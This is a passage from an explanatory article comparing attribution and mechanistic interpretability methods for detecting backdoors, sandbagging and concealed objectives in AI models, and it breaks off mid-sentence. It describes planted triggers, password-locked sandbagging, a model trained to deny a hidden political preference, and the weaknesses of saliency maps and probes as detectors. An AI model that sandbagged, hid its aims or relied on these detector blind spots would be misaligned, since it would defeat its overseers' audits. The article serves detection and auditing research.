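# Perturbation and attribution versus mechanistic methods for detecting deceptive or hidden behavior in AI models

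## What can be hidden in a model, and two ways of looking for it

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, a very long list of numbers, until the network's outputs fit its training data. Nobody writes the resulting behavior down as rules, so developers learn what a model does mostly by running it on test cases. Some behavior does not appear in those tests, such as a planted response to one rare input, an ability the model suppresses during evaluations, or a goal that its answers do not reveal.

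Researchers look for hidden behavior from outside a model and from inside it. Perturbation-based methods work from outside. They change the input, or add random noise to the model, and draw conclusions from how the output changes. Attribution methods, also called saliency methods, belong to the same group and score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Mechanistic methods work from inside. They read or edit a model's weights or its activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input) to learn what the model computes. Researchers have to test which approach to trust with a model built to hide something, and this is hard because for most real models nobody knows the right answer.

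### Backdoors, sandbagging and concealed objectives

A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a yellow Post-it note on it. The classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy on clean photographs. *BadNets* describes a customer who sends a network design to an outside firm and accepts the trained weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on her own held-out images. The backdoored network passes this check because none of her images shows a sign with a Post-it on it. Retraining the network on Swedish signs did not remove the backdoor, and the network performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

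Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on an evaluation. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add that the shortfall must be strategic, meaning that the developers or the model itself caused it deliberately. Companies and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how a model may be used, so a low score can be an advantage. A simple case is the password-locked model, which its developer trains to answer questions about, say, hazardous biology as a much weaker model would, unless the prompt contains a password. An examiner without the password gets a low score and can't tell from it whether the model is able or weak.

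A concealed objective is an aim that shapes a model's behavior but that the model does not admit when asked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a language model with a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, then trained it not to confess, so it denies the preference when asked directly. Each policy answer may seem defensible on its own, because the slant shows only across many answers. A systematic search for such an aim in a model that seems well behaved is called an alignment audit. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own hidden aims, credits the term to Marks and colleagues.

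Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give a more general reason why question-and-answer testing is insufficient. There are too many possible inputs to test, so evaluators use rules of thumb to choose among them and miss failures that occur only on other inputs. Casper and colleagues name backdoors as one such failure. They also point out that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

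### What an examiner may touch

An examiner with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets her see the weights and activations and compute gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as the input or a number inside the network changes. Casper and colleagues add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for training data, source code, documentation and the findings of the developer's own tests.

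"Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities from which a language model samples its next word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts fine-tuning (further training, on the examiner's own data) as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues had counted it as white-box. Tice and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for permission to alter the weights without seeing their values. This narrow sense is the most useful for hidden behavior because it describes an arrangement that a company might accept, in which an outsider could have noise added to a model's weights without being able to copy them.

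### Working from outside

Write $f(x)$ for the number under examination, for instance a classifier's score for "stop sign", and suppose the input $x$ has $d$ parts, which may be pixels, patches or words. The simplest attribution method removes one part and measures the fall:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with part $i$ blanked out. This method is called leave-one-out occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They moved a grey square across a picture and watched how the classifier's output changed, to find out whether the network was using the object or its surroundings. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to text by erasing words and phrases.

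Removing parts one at a time misses whatever they do in combination. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes many random subsets instead and fits a simple model to the results:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of the input, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros recording which parts were kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. The surrogate $g$ is usually a linear model with few terms, whose coefficients serve as the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words that drove its decisions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred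 in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy score didn't reveal that the classifier relied on a useless rule, but an explanation of one ordinary post was enough to expose it, because the classifier used the rule on ordinary posts.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all the parts. Then

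$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in the output when part $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the parts can be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only this one meets three conditions together. The scores add up to the model's output; an absent part gets a score of zero; and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when it has no complexity penalty and uses a particular choice of the weights $\pi_x$. Computing the values exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local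 Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, put the practical limit at around 20 parts, so users estimate the values by sampling.

Gradients are much cheaper. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the network near one given image by its best linear approximation and took the size of each pixel's slope, $|\partial f(x) / \partial x_i|$, as that pixel's importance. A single backward pass through the network yields all the slopes at once. The weakness is that a function can be flat at the very point where one happens to stand. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient method gives no credit to the only variable there is. Their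 remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and calculating them takes only 20 to 300 passes. They can differ from Shapley values. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credit the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey argue more broadly that every such score depends on a choice of what "absent" means, so two methods that chose differently can disagree without either being wrong. A worse problem is that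 some widely used saliency maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

### Working from inside

The crudest way to look inside a model is to examine statistics of its weights without running it. An examiner computes figures such as the size of the weight matrices or the spread of their entries for a large collection of models, some clean and some with planted flaws, then trains a classifier to separate the two groups. This method needs no trigger or test input, but it does require similar models already known to be clean or flawed.

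Most other inside methods start from activations. At each layer a network turns its input into a vector $h$, often thousands of numbers long. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on such vectors to predict a property such as lying:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the examiner fits $w$ and $b$ to labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies. A probe needs those examples in advance and gives a yes-or-no answer. *Spilling the Beans* points out that a probe can indicate that a model has a hidden aim without indicating what the aim is.

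A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of directions, or features, of which few are active at once:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

Training usually penalizes both the rebuilding error and the total size of the $a_k$. People or another language model then name each feature based on the texts that activate it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their models on 50 general questions and listed the 50 strongest features at every token (a word or piece of a word). The hope is that the list will include a feature whose name suggests the hidden behavior, even though nothing in the question explains its presence.

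Steering both reads and edits a model's activations. The examiner takes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, computes the difference $v$ between the activations they produce, and adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + cv$. Sheshadri and colleagues derived one of their vectors from pairs of honest and dishonest responses and added it at every token, hoping this would make the model reveal its secret.

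The last of the inside methods compares a model with its base, the version from before the suspect fine-tuning. An examiner runs both versions on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other to find what the fine-tuning changed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others in which a language-model agent given such comparisons inferred what a model's fine-tuning had been about significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method requires access to both versions, and an outside examiner may not have the base.

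### Where the line blurs

Some methods don't fit neatly into either group. Gradient saliency needs the weights, because it computes gradients with a backward pass through them, but it explains only one input at a time. Tice and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the weights as a test for sandbagging, which changes the model itself, but the examiner looks only at its scores. Steering, unlike occlusion, makes its change inside the model, and the evidence is the model's reply.

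| Method | Access | What the examiner changes | What the examiner reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values | Black-box | Parts of one input | Output scores |
| Input gradient, integrated gradients | White-box | Nothing, or the strength of one input | Slopes of the output |
| Prompt search on a language model | Black-box | The whole prompt | Replies |
| Random noise in the weights | Grey-box | Weights, unseen | Test scores |
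| Weight statistics | White-box | Nothing | Weights |
| Linear probe, sparse autoencoder | White-box | Nothing | Activations |
| Steering | White-box | Activations | Replies |
| Comparison with the base model | White-box, twice over | Nothing | Differences in activations or weights |

On language models, the outside approach is mostly prompt search, in which a person or a second language model writes many different prompts and reads the responses. Like occlusion, prompt search varies the input, but it doesn't score the words in the prompt. Researchers have tested classical attribution mainly on classifiers. Results from attribution and prompt search are not evidence about each other, so a saliency map's failure on an image network doesn't count against prompting a chatbot.

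### A toy trigger

A small example shows what attribution can and cannot do about a backdoor. Let

$$f(x) = b(x) + 10\,t_1 t_2$$

where $b(x)$ is the model's ordinary score for a text, $t_1$ equals 1 if the first trigger word is in the text and 0 if it is not, and $t_2$ does the same for the second. Assume that $b$ does not depend on either word. One trigger word alone has no effect, and the two together add 10.

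In a text that contains both words, deleting either one alone lowers the score by 10. Leave-one-out therefore gives each word 10, and the two scores add up to twice the real effect. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the words can be added. Whichever word is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 10, so each averages 5. Integrated gradients from an empty baseline also give each word 5, because the slope in $t_1$ is $10t_2$, which rises from 0 to 10 along the path, and $\int_0^1 10\alpha\,d\alpha = 5$. Sarpong and Commey work through the same case without the factor of ten and show how much the result depends on the baseline. If the path starts from a text that already contains the first word, the second word gets all the credit. LIME, with equal weight on the four possible combinations, also gives each word 5, but its linear fit credits the pair with only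 7.5 of the 10 points because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce a product. Although the numbers differ, every method identifies the right two words.

On a clean text, which contains neither trigger word, leave-one-out and Shapley both give the trigger words 0. The gradient does too, because the slopes in $t_1$ and $t_2$ are $10t_2$ and $10t_1$. If the text contains only the first word, the score is still unchanged, but the slope in $t_2$ is 10. Trigger inversion relies on slopes like this. It searches, usually with gradients, for a new input pattern that activates a suspected backdoor, while attribution does not search for new inputs.

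Could an examiner simply stumble on the trigger? Suppose it consists of three particular tokens in order, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000. A random three-token query hits it with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-15}$$

or about 8 in $10^{15}$. At a million queries a second the average wait would be around four years. Longer queries help less than one might think: a random text of 1,000 tokens has 998 places where the trigger could stand, which raises the chance to about 8 in $10^{12}$. Real examiners send sensible text and not random tokens, which improves the odds if the trigger is an everyday phrase and ruins them if it is gibberish.

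Attribution explains an input that one already has. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that the same limit applies to image networks, where a method that works from a dataset cannot discover a trojan unless the dataset already contains the trigger. Methods that look inside the model avoid this limit only in part. In the toy model, the factor of 10 is always in the weights, so weight statistics, or a comparison with the base model's weights, might reveal it without the trigger. But activations, like outputs, depend on the input. On a clean text, the parts of the network that compute $t_1$ and $t_2$ are at zero, so a probe or a sparse autoencoder cannot detect the backdoor unless it leaves some other trace.

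The odds of finding a trigger matter less for sandbagging and concealed objectives. A password-locked model underperforms on every test question that lacks the password, so the examiner already has inputs that produce the hidden behavior, but must distinguish it from a real lack of ability. A political loyalty may similarly affect many policy answers without needing a trigger phrase.

### Scoring a detector

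Testing whether a detection method works requires a model whose flaw is already known. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. The street-sign classifier, the password-locked model and the model with the Russian sympathies are all examples. How well they represent models whose flaws arise unplanned is open to dispute, because planted flaws could be either easier or harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make planted aims easier to find than aims that emerged diffusely. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, think that a model directly trained to underperform may be harder to catch than one that came to underperform by accident, partly because it doesn't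 need to reason about its plan in writing. They also suspect that further training recovers hidden ability more easily from password-locked models than it would from a model with its own reasons for sandbagging.

If the people who run a detector know which models have hidden flaws, that knowledge can influence their choices. An auditing game is meant to prevent this. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. These games are expensive, and the same people can't replay one once they know the answer, so some researchers now use AI agents as the investigators.

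In Taylor and colleagues' game, investigators received five models, two of which were sandbagging. In the first phase, they flagged all three models that were not sandbagging and missed one that was. If every model had been sandbagging, their readiness to flag models would have looked like skill. Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish elicitation, which means recovering a model's full ability whatever the cause of the shortfall, from detection, which requires flagging the sandbagging models without flagging the others. Outside a game, a false alarm can delay the release of a sound model, and after enough false alarms people stop acting on them.

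A detector's performance is usually summarized by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, which is useful but also its main defect, because anyone who uses a detector has to set a threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in language-model agents that use software tools, describes a linear probe for falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to give them on 1%.

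When deception is rare, a smaller share of alarms is genuine. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is deceptive and that these rates apply to each case. Among 100,000 cases, the 2% threshold catches about 57 of the 100 deceptive ones and raises 1,998 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 36 is genuine. The stricter threshold halves the false alarms to 999 but catches only 19 deceptive cases, so only about one alarm in 54 is genuine.

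## Saliency maps that fail basic checks

A detector's output must depend on the model being examined. This is a minimum requirement, to be checked before counting the detector's hits and false alarms. In 2018, a group based mainly at Google Brain found that some popular saliency methods for image classifiers appeared to fail it. The result started a long argument about how far to trust saliency maps. Most of that argument concerns image networks and dates from before 2023, but researchers have since applied the same tests to language models and to methods that examine a model's internals.

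### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. The second trains a new network on the same data with the labels shuffled. This network has to memorize its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If its saliency maps look like those of the properly trained network, the maps cannot be explaining how images relate to labels. In the paper's example, if an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, it never explained the link between the scan and its diagnosis.

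They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which takes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation failed. This method sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network, which makes the maps cleaner. Its maps did not change however much of the network was random. With shuffled labels they did change, but they still highlighted most of the digit.

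Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar too. The signs did not survive: the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A linear model shows why. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and a black baseline,

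$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i w_i$$

If random numbers replace $w$, every black pixel still scores zero, and bright pixels still get scores of larger magnitude on average than dim ones, although the signs are now random. A map of the magnitudes therefore still looks like the input image, and a viewer may mistake it for an explanation.

The maps that failed also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why this happens in a network with one convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which units are active in the small patch around it. Pixels in a uniform region share the same pattern of active units, so they get the same gradient. An edge produces a different pattern and therefore stands out, even if the weights are random. People often look to an object's outline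 for evidence of its class, so a map of edges makes a convincing explanation.

This matters for hidden behavior because a backdoored network and a clean one of the same design differ only in their weights. Write $M(x, \theta)$ for the map of image $x$ under weights $\theta$. If

$$M(x, \theta_{\text{clean}}) = M(x, \theta_{\text{backdoored}})$$

for every image, no way of reading the maps can separate the two networks, and any detector that relies on them has an AUROC of 0.5. It would be surprising if a method that missed the replacement of every weight could pick up the much smaller change that a backdoor makes. Passing the test is a weak recommendation, though, since it establishes only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

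### Objections to the checks

The first objection came from Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients. An earlier paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that integrated gradients does respond to the weights if one keeps the signs of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues' later paper reports results with and without signs, so the dispute is now mainly a warning about how to display a map.

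Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed failures in the 2018 checks to the test images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a sound method may highlight it for both a random network and a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network had to differ from the random network's. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on this task, but highlighted both halves for networks without that training. It did as well as the plain gradient, which the 2018 checks had ranked far above it.

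Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in the scoring. One common measure of resemblance between two maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny, so a method that outputs pure noise passes with an excellent score. Gradients of these networks do resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that the gradient passed.

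Binder and colleagues also objected to randomizing from the top down, because the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to some part of the image, such as the surface of a lake, randomizing the higher layers cannot make that part matter, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In their occlusion tests, which used blur, guided backpropagation clearly beat both the gradient and integrated gradients.

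The objection about lower layers is much weaker when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps in the 2018 study didn't change even then. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation does cover that case, so a failed check is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights. Both groups of critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model it explains.

### Whether maps help people find faults

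The checks compare saliency maps with other maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) instead asked whether maps help people find a defect. They planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and computed maps with 15 methods.

Attribution detected one of the four, a misleading background. The researchers pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest, and a network trained on these images sorted empty backgrounds into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy. The maps put weight on the background, and their similarity to the expected map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, although the expected map was partly built from each method's own response to the empty background. Compared with a stricter expected map that put all the weight on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08.

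The remaining faults were harder to see in the maps. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the map for a mislabeled image looked much the same as when the label was right, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99. When random numbers replaced the upper layers' weights, the maps from guided backpropagation and related methods barely changed, as in the 2018 tests. Maps of clothing pictures could look alike whether the network had learned from clothing or from something else.

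Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image) and integrated gradients, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 respectively for the sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. The model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but participants rejected it mostly because its predictions were wrong. Testers would not have that clue with a backdoored model, which behaves normally on ordinary images.

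The test images in that study contained the misleading background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case of a user who does not suspect the cue and may have no image that contains it. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knees or identified dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They classed a network as spurious if adding the cue changed its prediction to the cue's class for more than 85% of images from other classes, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

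On hand X-rays that carried the tag, maps from the spurious network matched the expected map with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But maps from the normal network also highlighted the tag, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, even though that network did not use it. An examiner who relied on the maps could therefore wrongly conclude that the normal network used the tag. Blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for it.

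Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps for X-rays without the tag would not alert anyone, but their results are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the spurious and the normal network's maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But to interpret that difference, a user would need a normal network for comparison and some idea of how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

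They also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on a misleading cue. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class, and a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median recommendations, again from 1 to 5, were:

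| Shown besides predictions | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more hesitant about the spurious model but did not lead them to reject it. Only the group that had both a warning and TCAV gave it a median rating below the midpoint. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that covers every type of explanation and argues that some types may reveal a cue the user does not know about.

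Both studies by Adebayo's group support a narrower use of attribution. It can confirm a visible cue that the examiner already suspects, provided that she computes the map for an image containing the cue and for the class that the cue favors. This assumes that nobody has interfered with the explanations, but Adebayo and colleagues cite several demonstrations that models can be made to produce misleading ones.

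### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that an entire family of methods can fail at a common task. The task is to infer from a feature's score how the model would respond to a small change in that feature, of at most $\delta$, such as whether its output would rise, fall or stay the same. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers used scores this way, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

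The theorem covers methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the output's difference from the baseline) and linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get on its own. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-value method, and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the small neighborhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions outside that neighborhood. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

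Suppose that a user has some rule for turning scores into a verdict. Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance that the rule detects the behavior when it is present, and specificity the worst-case chance that it gives no alarm when the behavior is absent. Then, for every such rule,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip that ignores the model already reaches 1.

A case with one feature shows what goes wrong. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1. Completeness then forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does in between or beyond. Take three models:

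$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \min(2x,\, 1), \qquad f_3(x) = \min(3x,\, 2 - x)$$

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so each gives the feature a score of 1. But when $x$ rises from 1 to 1.2, the output of $f_1$ rises to 1.2, that of $f_2$ stays at 1, and that of $f_3$ falls to 0.8. Functions that behave the same near the input can also give different scores. The function $f_4(x) = \min(x,\, 9x - 4)$ is identical to $f_1$ everywhere above 0.5, but it equals $-4$ at the baseline, so its score is 5. The general proof likewise fixes the model's behavior near the input and changes the function further away to give the score any chosen value.

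This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on ordinarily trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

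Their alternative is to query the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to find out whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could search a whole photograph for an unknown trigger this way.

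The theorem does not rule out using attribution to find a trigger that is already in the input. Complete methods are designed to divide the gap between a text's score and the baseline's among the words, which was the task in the earlier two-word example. The scores can mislead when a user treats them as predictions about other inputs. Later theory has found other limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, though scores for groups of features can. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still provide no information beyond the prediction itself.

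### Queries on unnatural inputs

Querying the model avoids the theorem but brings in a different problem, because the altered inputs are often unlike anything in the training data. Suppose an examiner covers part $i$ of a photograph with a grey square. Let $m_i$ be the average output over all realistic ways of filling that part, given the rest of the picture. The fall in the output then splits in two:

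$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) = \bigl[f(x) - m_i\bigr] + \bigl[m_i - f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the information in part $i$, and the second is the effect of the grey square itself. Training did not prepare the network for grey squares, so the second bracket can be large, and the examiner sees only the sum. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes the same problem in text, where a special mask token replaces a word. If that token did not appear in training, the scores depend partly on arbitrary factors such as the random seed.

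Retraining a model on altered inputs brings them into its training distribution, but the examiner is then studying a different model. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) raise this objection and add that the 2018 sanity checks also alter the model. They prefer to test attribution methods on planted triggers, where the right answer is known. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Few existing models meet the second condition when the change is deleting words.

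A backdoor's trigger, however, may be an unnatural input, such as a string of gibberish. In that case, someone searching for the backdoor wants to measure how the model behaves on strange inputs.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The sanity checks have become part of recommended practice. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the result of at least one. They advise against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning only on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's parameters.

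Recent work has found failures on text similar to those on images. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studied attribution in a controlled setting where neither particular words nor their positions should have signaled the class. If a method still scores certain words or positions higher in that setting, the bias comes from the method itself, much like guided backpropagation's bias toward edges.

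Attributions are harder to check for free-running text than for classifiers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) used a dataset of biographies, removed the source sentences that various methods had marked as important, and asked a language model to generate the text again. The removals had a limited effect because the model could write something plausible from memory. A small change in the output may therefore mean that the method chose the wrong sentences, or only that the model did not need them.

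*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a graph to track how each step of a model's output depends on the prompt and on earlier steps. In 40 comparisons on two models with eight billion parameters each, adding the graph to an existing attribution method improved its faithfulness score every time, by 11% on average. The scores come from altering the prompt, so the problem of unnatural inputs applies to them. The tasks were also ordinary questions with nothing concealed.

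Attribution can also be applied to a model's internals. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored the importance of 116 sparse-autoencoder features to a classifier, then steered the language model along each feature to measure the effect. The size of the scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated modestly with the size of the effect, at about 0.26 for a linear classifier. Their correlation with the direction of the effect was $-0.05$, indistinguishable from zero, whereas the linear classifier's own weights reached 0.41. This fits the impossibility theorem, under which a positive score need not mean that raising a feature raises the output.

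Since 2018, researchers have found that methods which read a model's internals can also produce plausible results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states a similar finding in its title, about the automatic scores that researchers use to judge whether internal features are meaningful (a transformer is the type of network behind current language models). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares sparse autoencoders with random baselines. An examiner who finds a feature labeled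 "deception" in a suspect model therefore needs to compare it with what the method produces when there is nothing to find, just as they would for a bright patch on a saliency map.

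## Finding planted flaws in classifiers with attribution and queries

The sanity checks can rule out a saliency method, but they cannot show that a map highlights the right part of an image, because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary classifier relied on. Researchers can solve this by planting a backdoor, so that they know what causes the decision. If a yellow square makes a network label every picture "tench" (a kind of fish), a good map of that decision should highlight the square. They first used this idea to score attribution methods, then moved to a harder problem in which the examiner has the network but no picture that contains the trigger.

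### Maps of images that contain the trigger

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted backdoors in 36 image classifiers and tested seven attribution methods on them. Half of the classifiers had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight triggers each, all 20 pixels wide, which differed in color, shape or texture and each led to a different wrong class. Four of the methods use gradients: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, GradCAM, and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The other three, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, need only the model's outputs. Feature ablation divides the image into a fixed grid and perturbs one group of pixels at a time.

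Lin and colleagues stamped the trigger onto 100 test photographs, computed a map for each, and drew the smallest rectangle that enclosed all the edges in the map. They scored this rectangle, $B'$, against the rectangle around the real trigger, $B$, in three ways. Intersection over union measures how well the two match:

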